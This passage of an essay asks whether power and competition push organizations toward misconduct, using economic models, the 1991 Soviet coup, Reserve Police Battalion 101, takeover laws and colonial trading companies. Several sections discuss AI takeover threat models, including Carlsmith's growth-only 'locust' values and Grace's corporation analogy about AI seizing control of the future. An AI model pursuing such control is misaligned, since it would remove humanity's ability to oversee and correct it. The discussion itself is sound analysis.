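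Shleifer explained how competition can spread misconduct through an industry. When one firm hires children and cuts its price, its competitors' profits fall. They are then willing to pay less for ethical conduct, and those that still refuse to hire children may go out of business. He found similar pressures behind corruption, high executive pay, manipulated earnings and the commercial ventures of universities. But competition favors only some kinds of misconduct. If an importer bribes an official to avoid a tariff, his costs fall and his rivals have to copy him, whereas a bribe on top of the full tariff raises his costs and gives him a reason to report the official.

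Moral pressure should therefore work best on organizations with money to spare. Shleifer's examples were Nike, which earns extra profit from its brand, and the wealthiest universities.

He nevertheless thought that competition would probably improve ethics in the long run. He was not persuaded by the usual argument that customers and investors eventually punish bad firms, since an ethical firm may not survive that long. He argued instead that competition makes societies richer, and that richer people are willing to pay more for ethical behavior, both in their own choices and through law enforcement. He also believed that people's moral views become less tribal as they get richer. For example, a rich country might enforce a ban on child labor. Every shirt maker would then pay the extra $2 for adult workers, the price could rise by about $2, and the competitive firm would still earn its $1.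 The firm would behave better because of a new outside limit, even if its owner's conscience had not changed.

Dewatripont and Tirole (2022), in *The Morality of Markets*, reached a different conclusion about the short run. In their model, each firm chooses a price and a level of ethical conduct, a, and its owners care about both profit and the effects on society. When firms can adjust their prices freely, each one chooses the level at which

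αW′(a) = c′(a) + φ′(a)

The left side is the value the owners place on the social benefit, per unit sold, of behaving slightly better. On the right, c′(a) is the extra production cost, and φ′(a) is the price cut needed to keep customers who prefer the less ethical version. φ′(a) is negative if customers prefer the more ethical version.

The equation does not depend on how many rivals the firm has. Under stiffer competition, cutting corners attracts more customers, but each customer is worth less because profit margins are smaller, and the two effects cancel exactly. Even a cartel would choose the same conduct, though it would charge more.

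In the shirt example, owners who value keeping children out of the factory at $3 a shirt will pay the $2 it costs, whether their market is protected or competitive, as long as the price can rise to cover it. Shleifer's competitive owner can't raise his price because his rivals still employ children. His scruples also depend on his income, unlike those of the owners in Dewatripont and Tirole's model.

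The result requires flexible prices and owners who think that twice as much harm is twice as bad. It also generally requires the cost of better conduct to rise in proportion to output. The model's predictions change when some of these assumptions fail:

| Situation | Effect of more competition on ethics |
|---|---|
| Firms set prices freely and can cover their costs | None |
| Prices are fixed and customers prefer the unethical version | Worse |
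| Prices are fixed and customers prefer the ethical version | Better |
| Prices are free, but the most ethical firms can barely break even | Their conduct falls toward that of the least ethical for-profit firm |
| Owners care about the act itself, however much harm it does | Worse if each firm sells more as a result, better if each sells less |

An example of the second row is a doctor who prescribes opioids to patients who want them, for a fee set by an insurer. Shleifer's reasoning suggests that a higher fee would help, since a richer doctor can better afford to refuse. In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, a higher fee makes things worse because the doctor loses more income by turning a patient away. A large profit per customer is a form of power, and it can make misconduct more tempting as well as making good conduct more affordable.

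The fourth row comes closest to Shleifer's account. When competition is intense, a single for-profit entrant can lower the standards of a whole field of nonprofits to its own. Dewatripont and Tirole cite a 2005 study by Arnould and colleagues, which found that nonprofit hospitals paid more attention to net income where they faced more competition from for-profit ones. In the model, however, standards need not fall to zero, because customers, workers and investors may still care about ethics. A later section describes experiments on competition and morals that test some of these ideas directly.

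Slack inside a firm also matters. In *Incentives and Ethics*, an earlier version of their work, Dewatripont and Tirole (2019) found that a company behaves more ethically than its owners want only if its managers receive rents, meaning they get more from the job than it takes to keep them there. Managers without rents have to do what the owners want.

### When survival replaces the goal

Sociologists reached a similar conclusion by studying parties, agencies and charities, where profit is not the official goal. Michels attributed the drift he saw in German socialist parties to what he called the iron law of oligarchy. A mass party needs full-time officials to run its finances, newspapers and campaigns. These officials become hard to replace because they acquire skills and contacts that ordinary members lack. They also come to depend on the party for their living, so they avoid any confrontation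 that might lead the government to ban it. In August 1914, three years after Michels published his book, the German Social Democrats voted in parliament to fund the war, after years of campaigning against war. They did so partly out of fear for the organization and partly out of patriotism, so the vote is imperfect evidence for his law.

In 1940, Robert Merton described how rules can displace the goals they were meant to serve. Bureaucracies train and promote people for following procedure, and many officials come to value procedure for its own sake. Merton's example was Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian pilot who had flown for an American expedition to Antarctica. Officials refused him American citizenship because the expedition had interrupted his five years of continuous residence in the United States.

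Philip Selznick's 1949 study of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams and promoted development in a poor region, found another way an organization's goals can change. To win local support, the agency handed much of its farm program to the state agricultural colleges and their allies. Those allies favored better-off farmers, and the agency ended up opposing other federal programs it might have been expected to support.

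Success left the polio foundation mentioned earlier without a goal. After the Salk vaccine proved effective in 1955, polio was disappearing, but the foundation still had a national network of volunteers and fundraisers. In a 1957 study of the volunteers, David Sills argued that an organization in this position could find a new goal. In 1958 the foundation turned to birth defects.

Power plays a different part in each of these cases. Michels's officials could drift from the party's program because members had little control over them. Merton blamed discipline and career incentives, which a weak organization can have too. In Selznick's case, the Tennessee Valley Authority compromised because it needed allies. With more power it might have pursued its original program more faithfully, so the case counts against the view that power loosens an organization's devotion to its goal. The polio foundation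 fits the view best, since it had plenty of slack and used it on something new.

An organization that drifts from its official goal may become more single-minded about survival, as Michels's parties did. The polio foundation could have closed once the vaccine worked, but an organization that pursues its own survival can never finish.

### Values that seek only growth

In a July 2025 talk, *Can Goodness Compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked what happens if competition favors such goals over a very long time. He was discussing value systems rather than companies or charities, in a distant future where AI does nearly all the work, but his argument also applies to this view.

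Carlsmith distinguished two ways competition can do harm. In an arms race, both sides would prefer to spend less, so an agreement can help both. The problem is harder when one side's values give it an advantage. People often assume this can't happen, because anyone with good values can copy a ruthless rival's methods and use the gains differently. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, called this the strategy-stealing assumption.

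Carlsmith's main counterexample is a "locust-like" value system, whose holders want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. These locusts might burn up an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Someone who wanted to use the galaxy for anything else, even making paperclips, would not do this. The others could not negotiate a slower race either, because the locusts like racing. Competitors might also gain an advantage by being willing to lie, or by never asking whether their strategy causes suffering.

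Carlsmith was unsure how serious the problem is. If defending territory in space is much easier than attacking it, slower growers could keep what they have, and a commenter on the transcript put the chance of that at perhaps 80%. Carlsmith also thought that a locust world might still contain some good things, such as consciousness, if all sufficiently intelligent agents are conscious. He concluded that the best futures would probably need strong limits on competition with locust-like values, but worried that these limits could lead to tyranny or stagnation.

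He also noted that competition may reward anyone who starts to value power or growth for its own sake. Michels's officials changed in a similar way when they began to treat the party as an end in itself. If that happens often enough during a long contest, the winner may not want a quiet life. Hicks guessed that monopolists would often be people who dislike extra effort, but a contest that rewards love of growth would tend to produce the opposite kind. In the model, an organization with v = 1 that outlasted its rivals and escaped all penalties would choose an intensity of 5, more than eight times the 0.6 that competition had required of the drug companies.

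## The view that restraint comes from the people inside

An organization whose only goal was growth would still have to hire people, and most people care about other things as well. They have consciences, families and reputations, which still influence them at work. On this view, that is the main reason organizations hold back. In the model, v is large for most people in any organization, so the organization would pursue its goal only slightly harder if the penalties disappeared.

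Staff can hold an organization back in several ways, and not all of them require good people. A clerk may refuse to falsify a pollution report because he thinks it wrong. An engineer may refuse because her profession has its own rules, which she learned before she joined the company and will still follow after she leaves. Some of this restraint comes from outside the company, since a professional body can take away her license. Owners, engineers and sales staff who want different things from the same budget can also keep a firm from pursuing any one goal too far, even if none of them acts from conscience.

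Employers may even prefer people who hold back. In the AI Impacts list of counterarguments, Katja Grace suggests from anecdotes that employers often favor staff who predictably follow rules over those who advance the company in unexpected ways. That seems plausible, because a manager who burned down a competitor's laboratory would probably alarm his own boss.

### A disaster that has not happened

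Grace's comparison of corporations with AI, mentioned in the first section, supplies a different kind of evidence. Applied to corporations, the premises of the argument about AI become:

1. Corporations pursue goals. It pays to build them that way, and a corporation whose aims conflict has some reason to make them consistent.
2. The outcomes they want are about as bad as an empty universe. Almost any goal gives its holder a reason to control everything, and a future that leaves out something people care about may be worth very little to them. Maximizing revenue is a goal that would serve a company well for a time and then do great harm. Even if somebody found a safe goal, nobody knows how to make a corporation pursue exactly that goal.
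3. Corporations can take control of the future from everyone else, either quickly, through superior technology and strategy, or slowly, by accumulating wealth and influence.

Applied to corporations, the argument about AI implies that the future will very likely be very bad. A few parts don't apply, such as a reason that concerns how engineers train AI, but Grace doesn't think the argument needs them. That disaster has not happened, and corporations share enough of our goals that many people are glad corporations exist.

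The absence of a disaster is only moderate evidence against the premises, because the slow route to control could take any amount of time. Still, if the argument were sound, people would probably be much more frightened of ordinary companies such as supermarkets. The argument must therefore be wrong or incomplete, and the three differences Grace offers lead to different predictions about the effects of more power.

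If corporations are harmless because they are not smart enough, the third premise fails, and a more capable corporation might be dangerous. *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article on the AI reference site Arbital, gives some reasons to think their intelligence is limited. A thousand employees can do more work than one but can't think a thousand times faster, and companies that try to redesign themselves tend to get stuck in their own regulations.

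If corporations are not coherent enough, the first premise fails. Arbital likewise says that the people in a company don't all work toward the same goal, so the company as a whole often doesn't act as if it is pursuing one. More power would then change little unless it also made companies more coherent, a possibility discussed in a later section.

Grace's remaining suggestion is that corporations can be "somewhat reined in" because they consist of humans. This could mean that governments restrain corporations from outside by fining or jailing those humans, or that the humans restrain them from inside. Only the second reading supports the view in this section, and we can't tell which reading is right from the fact that companies haven't destroyed the world. Two years later, *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, a list by Grace and Nathan Young, still noted the need to explain why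 human groups are not an existential risk.

### Governments, and the reply from power

*Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, the reply mentioned in the first section, extends the argument to more powerful organizations. Governments have built large nuclear arsenals and have apparently come close to using them several times. Some have seized great power and brought disaster on millions. The reply also suggests that some companies might keep nuclear weapons if governments let them, which would mean that companies behave well partly because governments restrain them.

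This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks human staff are enough to make an organization safe, because governments employ humans too. It is less of a problem for the claim that human staff make organizations hold back, because governments are far bigger than companies, and a bigger organization does more damage even when it pursues its goals no more intensely. The near misses with nuclear weapons don't settle the question either, since the people who stopped short may have acted out of scruple or fear of retaliation. The reply itself leaves open whether the record of governments supports the argument about AI. No government has ruled everyone, and none seems to last forever.

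Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, argue that AI differs from corporations mainly in power. They expect people to keep building more capable AI until it can overpower humanity, but they see no clear way for a corporation to reach that point, because it contains too few people. A company with two million employees has about one in every 4,000 people alive. A corporation might still become dangerous if its members coordinated extremely well, but they only partly share one another's values, and poor coordination makes them much less effective.

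In Jenner and Treutlein's answer, members' differing values matter because they make the company clumsy, not because members act on conscience. A company that overcame this clumsiness would be more dangerous. On their account, the record of corporations is mostly evidence of how weak corporations are. They also think that economic competition could lead to very bad outcomes in the long run, though much more slowly than AI is improving, if at all.

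### Leaders' values and subordinates' values

So far "the people inside" has included everyone from the chief executive to the night guard. But subordinates' values are an outside limit on the leader. Soldiers who refuse to shoot because they think it is wrong, for example, restrain their general. An organization can therefore be restrained by its members' values even if its leader has none.

In the model, we can divide v into the leader's own scruples and the trouble that the staff's scruples cause the leader through refusals, leaks, resignations and deliberate slowness. Suppose a chief executive has scruples of 1, his staff add 14, and penalties add 5. The total is 20, so the company chooses 0.25, as both drug companies did. If the penalties vanish, its choice rises only to 10/30, or 0.33, the same as the scrupulous company's. But if the chief executive can also replace his staff with people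 who will do whatever he asks, it rises to 10/2, or 5. An investigator who saw only that the company stayed mild after deregulation would correctly conclude that values were restraining it, but might then trust the chief executive when most of the restraint came from his staff.

The philosopher Hannah Arendt thought every ruler faces this limit. She wrote in *On Violence* that even a totalitarian ruler who governs by torture needs secret police and informers (quoted in Hannah Arendt Center, 2013). She thought only robot soldiers could remove the limit, and in *Reflections on Violence* (1969) she had already quoted a forecast that such soldiers were a few years away. A later section considers what happens when AI replaces human staff.

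However, needing helpers limits a ruler only if the helpers object. They may share his aims or be more zealous than he is, and people who do object may still obey. How much subordinates restrain their leaders is therefore a factual question, and the answer differs greatly between two well-documented cases.

### Moscow, August 1991

In August 1991 a committee organized by the KGB head, Vladimir Kryuchkov, held the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, at his holiday villa and sent tanks into Moscow. The defense minister, Dmitry Yazov, was a member. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, held out in the Russian parliament building with a large crowd around it. The coup collapsed within three days.

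The usual account is that subordinates stopped the Soviet coup of August 1991. Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *The August Coup* says soldiers and elite KGB units refused to fire on the demonstrators or disperse them. The Christian Science Monitor's *The Soviet August Coup still resonates 20 years later* traces the coup's collapse to the KGB's Alpha commandos, who refused to storm the Russian parliament building. The Spectator's *The botched coup that presaged the end of the Soviet Union* (2026), a review of historian Robert Service's new book, says the army's refusal to fire guaranteed the coup's failure.

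*The Russian Military's Role in Politics* (Brusstar and Jones 1995), a study for the Institute for National Strategic Studies in Washington, found much less defiance. There is no evidence that any general refused Yazov's orders when he told the high command about the state of emergency, and the tanks arrived on schedule. On August 20 senior officers met to plan an attack on the White House, and nobody there refused either. Pavel Grachev, who commanded the airborne troops, later testified that he had doubts about the plan but kept them to himself. Meanwhile, Grachev and the head of the air force were promising Yeltsin's side that they would defy an order to attack.

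They never had to keep that promise. That night Yazov heard how big the crowd was, took the air force chief's advice and told the troops to halt. Brusstar and Jones conclude that the crowd, and the prospect of heavy bloodshed or even civil war, deterred him from ordering the assault. Only a few troops went over to Yeltsin, but Brusstar and Jones also conclude that commanders at every level, though willing to deploy troops, were unwilling to use them, and that this reluctance doomed the coup.

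It is hard to say how much of the reluctance came from conscience. The journalist Alexander Golts pointed out in *The Military's Role in Defeating the Coup* (The Moscow Times, 2011) that Soviet troops had shot peaceful demonstrators at Novocherkassk in 1962, and that the Kremlin had used the army against nationalist movements in the Caucasus and the Baltic republics between 1988 and 1990. After soldiers broke up a demonstration in Tbilisi in 1989, the politicians blamed the general in charge. Officers learned to expect that they would get orders by telephone and be blamed afterward, and in 1991 the plotters again refused to put their orders in writing. According to Grachev, he and his deputies refused an order to arrest Yeltsin, and the commander of Alpha agreed to refuse too. Golts thought that Grachev, who later became Yeltsin's defense minister, mainly wanted to end up on the winning side.

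The political scientist Naunihal Singh has a theory of coups that would explain this behavior without appealing to soldiers' scruples. Under this theory, described in War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, soldiers back whichever side they expect their peers to back, even if they dislike that side. Singh argues that the plotters of 1991 had far more force than Yeltsin's supporters, but this didn't matter because Yeltsin was better at shaping what people believed.

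Some of the restraint probably did come from values. A crowd can't physically stop a column of tanks. It can only make an attack bloody, which deters a commander who objects to bloodshed or fears the consequences. Muscovites also brought the soldiers food and put flowers in the barrels of their tanks (Carnegie Endowment, 2011), which must have made it harder for the soldiers to see them as enemies. But the same army had fired on civilians before, and the clearest change by 1991 was in what officers expected to happen to them afterward. The case shows that subordinates can stop a leader who nominally commands overwhelming force, but it is weak evidence that they will do so when they expect him to win.

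### Reserve Police Battalion 101

The second case comes closer to isolating conscience, because the commander offered to excuse his men. On July 13, 1942, Reserve Police Battalion 101, a German unit of about 500 men, arrived at the Polish village of Józefów with orders to shoot about 1,500 Jewish women, children and elderly people. *One Day in Jozefow* (Browning, 1991) reconstructs the day from the interrogations of 210 former members. Nobody had picked the men for the task. Most were working-class men from Hamburg who had grown up before the Nazis took power. The men's average age was 39, and about a quarter belonged to the Nazi Party.

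Their commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, told them about the orders with tears in his eyes and said that any of the older men who did not feel up to it could step out. One man did. A captain began to berate him, but Trapp silenced the captain, and ten or twelve more stepped forward. During the day others asked for different work and mostly got it. Some hid near the trucks or missed on purpose, but most of the men kept shooting until dusk.

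In the closing chapter of *Ordinary Men* (reprinted 2024), his book on the battalion, Browning estimated that 80 to 90% of the men became killers, though almost all of them were horrified at first. Fear of punishment explains little of this. In hundreds of postwar trials, no defendant could document a case in which refusing to kill unarmed civilians had led to the dire punishment they claimed was inevitable. Trapp protected one lieutenant in the battalion who refused openly, and the lieutenant later returned to Hamburg and got a promotion. Others who refused were given extra guard duty and not promoted, penalties that were not comparable to the killing they had refused to do.

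Browning puts most weight on conformity. The battalion had to carry out the shooting regardless, so a man who stepped out left the work to his comrades and risked becoming an outcast among the only people around him. Most of those who refused said they were too weak to kill, which implied no criticism of the others. Some also explained that they had businesses at home and didn't need a career in the police. How much hatred of Jews contributed is uncertain, because the interrogators hardly asked about it and the men didn't bring it up.

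The men's consciences did affect what they did when nobody was watching. Many of the men avoided shooting infants despite their orders, and some let people escape when they were on patrol. But loyalty to one another is also a value, and here it worked against restraint. Trapp, himself a subordinate, complained bitterly about his orders and spent the day away from the shooting, but he had his battalion carry out the orders in full.

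Refusals had so little effect partly because the men were replaceable. If a fifth of 500 men decline, 400 remain, and one company at Józefów did its shooting in squads of about 35. The same rate of refusal can matter much more in a chain of command. If an order must pass through five officers, each with an independent 20% chance of refusing, it gets through only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). This helps explain why a few reluctant commanders had so much effect in Moscow.

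People don't refuse independently, though. Browning compares the battalion with the experiments of Stanley Milgram, a psychologist who told volunteers to give another person what they believed were increasingly painful electric shocks. Milgram varied the situation:

| Situation | Volunteers who obeyed to the end |
|---|---|
| They hear the victim | About two-thirds |
| They hear and see the victim | 40% |
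| They must force the victim's hand onto the plate | 30% |
| They only assist, and someone else gives the shocks | Nearly all |
| Others in their group refuse first | 10% |

The volunteers believed the shocks would do no lasting harm, so the percentages don't apply to a massacre. Still, the pattern fits both cases fairly well. In Moscow, senior officers could sound one another out before committing themselves, while at Józefów each man had to decide within moments, in front of comrades who were mostly standing still.

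The fourth row covers the period after Józefów, when the battalion mostly surrounded ghettos and guarded the people it put on trains to the death camp at Treblinka. Auxiliaries recruited from Soviet prisoners of war did much of the close-range violence. Years later the policemen spoke of these deportations with detachment, as if they had hardly taken part. By the end of 1942 almost no Jews remained alive in the northern part of the district.

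Refusing was unusually easy at Józefów, since Browning knew of no other commander who had so openly invited his men not to take part in a killing. Browning concluded that the offer "did not matter". We can't judge from one battalion how often subordinates restrain their leaders. But if so few men declined when refusing was so easy, a leader whose hold on power is secure probably has little to fear from his staff's private disgust, unless they can find out that others share it.

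## Companies protected from rivals and takeovers

Between 1985 and 1991, 30 American states passed laws to make hostile takeovers difficult. In a hostile takeover, an outsider (a raider) buys control of a company against its managers' wishes and often replaces them. Badly run companies had risked such takeovers, so the laws made many managers harder to dismiss. If fear of raiders had been driving companies toward profit, they should have pursued it less once the laws passed. If that fear had been holding back ambitious managers, they should have started expanding their companies, which economists call empire building.

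Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, used these laws to study what managers want when shareholders have less control over them. Managers may care less about profits than shareholders do, because most managers lose little when profits fall. In a sample of large public companies, 90% of chief executives owned less than 5% of their firm.

Raiders in the 1980s often borrowed the purchase price and repaid it by selling parts of the company. The new laws, known as business combination laws, made a large new shareholder wait three to five years before merging with the company or selling its assets, unless the board had agreed beforehand. Managers usually have a lot of influence over the board, so the laws gave them something close to a veto over these takeovers.

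### Two plants in New York

Comparing companies before and after a law could mislead, since a local boom might raise wages in the same year. Bertrand and Mullainathan addressed this by comparing plants in the same state whose owners were incorporated in different states. A company follows the corporate law of the state where it is incorporated, wherever its factories are. They give the example of two plants in New York, one belonging to a company incorporated in Delaware and the other to a company incorporated in California. When Delaware passed its law in 1988, only the Delaware company's managers gained new protection, though both plants faced the same New York economy.

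Suppose that after the law, hourly pay rose from $10.00 to $10.60 at the Delaware company's plant and from $10.00 to $10.50 at the California company's plant. The 50 cents that both gained reflects conditions in New York. The other 10 cents, or 1%, is the estimated effect of the law. Bertrand and Mullainathan made this kind of comparison across about 1,000 manufacturing companies, using data from 1976 to 1995.

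| Outcome | Change after the law |
|---|---|
| Production workers' wages | Up about 1% |
| White-collar wages | Up about 4% |
| Plants closed or sold each year | Down about 2 percentage points, from 9% |
| Plants built or bought each year | Down 1 to 2 points, from about 6.5% |
| Number of plants, employment, capital and output | No significant change |
| Productivity rank within the industry | Down about one percentile |
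| Return on capital | Down about 0.8 points, from about 21% |

Companies sometimes lobbied for these laws. In Arizona, executives of the bus company Greyhound practically wrote the bill. But a single lobbying company can't explain changes at hundreds of others, and where yearly data existed, none of the changes had begun in the year before a law passed. The white-collar figures are weaker evidence than the rest because they come from only four years of data and don't allow the comparison within states.

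Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that the average manager wants the quiet life Hicks described rather than an empire. Managers who felt safer closed fewer plants and opened fewer. Closing a plant means laying people off and facing their union, and opening one means finding a project and perhaps learning a new industry. The one sign of empire building was at head offices, where staff numbers grew by roughly a tenth. Higher wages are harder to interpret, because a manager may pay more if he thinks his workers deserve it or if he wants fewer complaints.

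These effects are modest. A company whose return on capital falls from 21% to 20% is still pursuing profit. But it may still have rivals, and competition from them could be pushing it to pursue profit, as the threat of a takeover used to.

Giroud and Mueller (2009), in *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?*, checked this by sorting companies according to how concentrated their industries were. They measured concentration by adding up the squares of the firms' market shares. An industry with four equal firms scores 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. The score rises to 0.52 if one firm has 70% of the market and the other three have 10% each. After the laws passed, return on assets fell by 1.5 percentage points in the most concentrated fifth of industries and by only 0.1 points in the least concentrated fifth. The larger drop is substantial compared with the average return of 7.4%. Wages,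 overheads and the cost of supplies rose only in concentrated industries. Giroud and Mueller found no increase in investment or acquisitions.

These results suggest that Alchian and Kessel were partly right that the threat of a takeover keeps monopolists working for profit, since firms with few rivals relaxed when that threat weakened. But Giroud and Mueller still found slack after leaving regulated utilities out of their sample, so the profit caps that Alchian and Kessel blamed can't be the whole explanation.

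### Whether the laws gave managers any power

All of this assumes that the laws made managers safer, and there are good reasons to doubt it. Karpoff and Wittry (2015), in *Institutional and political economy considerations in natural experiments*, pointed out that 38 states had an earlier set of very strong antitakeover laws, which the Supreme Court in effect struck down in June 1982. A study that treats 1976 to 1988 as a period without protection is therefore wrong about roughly half of it. Some companies also had takeover defenses of their own, and others had lobbied for the new laws.

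Karpoff and Wittry first reproduced earlier findings on seven outcomes, including return on assets, investment and debt. When they accounted for these complications, the effect of business combination laws was no longer statistically significant for four of them. They still thought the laws could be useful for research. Bertrand and Mullainathan had partly addressed the concern about the earlier laws by repeating their main plant-level tests using only the years from 1987 on. Production wages still rose, and plant openings, plant closings and productivity still fell.

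A more damaging objection is that Delaware's 1988 law may have added little to the protection managers already had from the poison pill. This plan lets every shareholder except the raider acquire new shares, which shrinks the raider's stake and makes the takeover ruinously expensive. Delaware's highest court approved poison pills in 1985, and a board can adopt one in a day. Legal scholars therefore argue that even a company without a pill is protected by the one it could adopt, which they call a "shadow pill".

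Baker (2023) added a statistical objection in *State Antitakeover Provisions Don't Actually Do Much*. States passed their laws in different years, so the standard method sometimes compares companies that have just gained protection with companies that gained it earlier. Suppose protection raises costs by another $1 per worker each year, and one state passes its law at the start of 1985 and another at the start of 1989. Between the start of 1988 and the start of 1991, costs rise by $3 in the first state and $2 in the second. A researcher who uses the first state as the comparison will conclude that the second state's law cut costs by $1, when it raised them by $2.

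Baker reanalyzed Karpoff and Wittry's seven outcomes with methods that avoid such comparisons. Nearly all the estimates for business combination laws were close to zero. Laws endorsing poison pills may have led companies to borrow slightly more, though most theories predict that managers protected from takeovers will borrow less.

Baker did not retest wages or plant closings, so Bertrand and Mullainathan's most distinctive results still stand, though they rest on a method he has shown to be unreliable. His argument is also about the laws rather than managers. If boards could already block any raider, the laws gave managers no extra security, and we can't learn from them how extra security affects people. Share prices are some evidence that the laws did matter, since investors probably would not have reacted to laws that changed nothing. Giroud and Mueller found that prices fell by about 0.3%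 on average around the first newspaper reports of each law, and by about 0.7% in the most concentrated third of industries.

Researchers have also used these laws so often that some of their findings may be due to chance. Baker cites a count of 81 papers. If each had tested one effect that did not exist, about four would still have reported a statistically significant result at the usual 5% threshold.

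*The Effect of Takeover Protection in Quiet Life and Bonding Firms* (Fich, Harford and Yore, 2024) suggests that averages may hide opposite effects in different kinds of firm. It estimates how much investors value an extra dollar of cash held by a company. They should value it at less than a dollar if they expect managers to waste it. The figure was about 62 cents for the average company without a business combination law, and it rose by about 24 cents when a law passed. In concentrated industries with little threat from imports, it fell by 26 to 30 cents. It rose at companies with one very important business customer, perhaps because the customer no longer had to fear that a raider would take over and break the company's promises. The paper relies on the same state laws, so anyone persuaded by the shadow pill argument will doubt these results too.

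I put moderate weight on the quiet life hypothesis, mainly because of the contrast between competitive and uncompetitive industries. The opposite prediction has much less support. Supporters and critics disagree about whether protected companies eased off, but none found reliable signs that these companies expanded faster or earned more profit.

### Competition and ethics

A company that pursues profit less intensely may still treat people badly. If competition can make ethical conduct too expensive, as Shleifer argues, companies protected from it should behave better. Researchers have tested parts of that idea on individuals and companies.

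Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, ran probably the most thorough experiment on whether competition affects how morally people behave. Earlier experiments had produced conflicting results, but they had also created competition and measured morality in different ways. Huber and colleagues therefore invited many teams to design an online experiment on the question. They received 95 designs, drew 50 at random and ran the 45 that the teams finished. They randomly assigned 18,123 people to these experiments, about 400 to each, half with competition and half without.

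In one design, participants solved puzzles and reported their own scores, earning 10 pence for each correct answer they claimed. Those in the competitive version earned another 70 pence if they claimed more than a randomly chosen rival. The experimenters measured how much people exaggerated. In another design, participants moved sliders on a screen, and in the competitive version the best of 25 players won £10. Everyone then decided how much of 50 pence to give to charity.

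Competition made behavior slightly worse on average, by about 0.09 standard deviations. If we pick one person who competed and one who didn't, the competitor will have behaved worse about 52 times in 100, compared with 50 if competition had no effect. Results also varied between designs far more than chance would explain. Competition clearly worsened behavior in four designs and clearly improved it in one. Huber and colleagues calculated that the result of a single randomly chosen design could plausibly fall anywhere from a moderate harm to a smaller benefit, so one experiment of this kind is weak evidence.

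In 26 of the designs, behaving badly could help a participant win, as with the exaggerated puzzle scores. Shleifer's theory suggests competition should do more damage in those designs. Huber and colleagues found no strong evidence of this, though they had little statistical power to detect it. The experiments test whether competition changes how people behave. They don't test Shleifer's other concern, that competition drives out people who behave well, because no participant could go out of business.

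Flammer (2015), in *Does Product Market Competition Foster Corporate Social Responsibility?*, found an effect in the other direction among real companies. The study matched 254 companies exposed to more foreign competition by 34 large cuts in American import tariffs, from 1992 on, with similar companies whose industries had no such cut. The exposed companies improved more on an index of social responsibility, which covers areas such as treatment of employees, product quality and the environment.

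This is only a weak challenge to the view that restraint comes from outside. Flammer argued that companies used good conduct to distinguish themselves from foreign rivals they couldn't beat on price. The effect was stronger for firms that sold to consumers, and firms focused on customers and employees rather than the environment or society at large. Flammer quotes the head of General Electric saying of its environmental program that "it was never about corporate social responsibility." The index also counted only good deeds, so a company could have improved its score without reducing any harm it did.

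*Competition Laws, Norms and Corporate Social Responsibility*, which covers 48 countries from 2002 to 2015, supports Flammer, finding that stricter competition laws were associated with more responsible conduct. According to a summary by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2020), the increase was larger at firms that started with more market power, and about twice as large in countries with stronger social norms. But *Does Market Competition Dampen Environmental Performance?* reports that in China, firms facing more competition had worse environmental records. A plausible explanation is that competition rewards whatever customers will pay for, as it does in Dewatripont and Tirole's model when prices are fixed.

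### The East India Company in Bengal

The East India Company gained far more power than the companies in these studies, which gained only a little security. It was a London trading company with a legal monopoly on British trade with Asia, and by the 1760s it also had an army. In August 1765 the Mughal emperor, who had lost a war to the company, granted it the right to collect taxes in Bengal and neighboring territory, where more than 20 million people lived.

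Robert Clive, the company's governor in Bengal, told the directors he expected this to bring in 25 million rupees a year. Running the government and army would cost 6 million, the local ruler would get 4.2 million and the emperor 2.6 million. That would leave 12.2 million rupees, or about £1.65 million, for the company. Shareholders soon raised their dividend from 6% to 10%, and by 1771 it was 12.5%.

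A year later the company could not pay its debts, and in 1773 it needed a government loan of £1.4 million. Wars and unsold tea were partly to blame, but so were its own officers. They earned small salaries and expected to make their fortunes on the side. A parliamentary committee counted nearly £2.2 million in gifts from Bengal's rulers to company officers and others between 1757 and 1765. Officers also traded for themselves, and used the company's authority to avoid taxes and dictate prices. William Bolts, a former employee with a grudge, claimed that weavers had to accept 15 to 40% less than their cloth would fetch in the open market.

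The company's own tax collection was ruthless too. The rains failed in 1769, and the famine that followed killed perhaps a third of Bengal's people, according to Warren Hastings, who became governor in 1772. Some modern historians think the toll was much lower. Land revenue was about 15.3 million rupees in the year before the famine and about 15.7 million in 1771–72, when there were far fewer people to pay it. Hastings told the directors that officials had kept revenue up by force.

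The East India Company's shareholders wanted dividends, but its officers in Bengal wanted to go home rich. Local rulers could no longer resist the officers, and letters from the directors took about half a year to arrive. With so little to stop them, the officers pursued wealth energetically and did enormous harm, while the company came close to ruin. This fits the view that restraint is imposed from outside, but it is poor evidence that power makes a company more devoted to its official goal.

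### The Hudson's Bay Company's beavers

The Hudson's Bay Company, which received a royal charter in 1670, bought beaver pelts from Native hunters in what is now Canada and sold them in London. It had no rivals in some places and strong ones in others, so researchers can compare how the same firm behaved with and without competition.

Economic historians Ann Carlos and Frank Lewis used the company's trading records to estimate how many beavers lived around its posts between 1700 and 1763. Around Fort Albany and York Factory, where French traders competed for pelts, the company paid more for them, hunters trapped more, and the beaver population fell. Around Fort Churchill, which the French did not reach, the population stayed close to the level that would support the largest permanent harvest.

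A simple version of the arithmetic that biologists use shows why this number matters. Suppose an area can support 100,000 beavers, and a population of P grows each year by

0.3 × P × (1 − P/100,000)

With 50,000 beavers the yearly growth is 7,500, the highest possible, so hunters can take 7,500 a year forever. If they take 9,000 a year, the population shrinks, and by the time it reaches 25,000 it grows by only 5,625 a year. A company that expects to be the only buyer next year loses by letting the population shrink. A company with rivals may not, because they could buy the pelts of any beavers it spares.

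The contrast became sharper after 1821, when the company merged with its main rival, the North West Company, and gained a monopoly over much of the region. George Simpson, who ran its operations in North America, introduced quotas to let beaver numbers recover, with mixed success. In the Oregon Country, where American trappers were free to compete, he sent expeditions to trap all the beaver so that the Americans would have no reason to come. Simpson gave both orders within a few years, so a change in values can't explain the difference.

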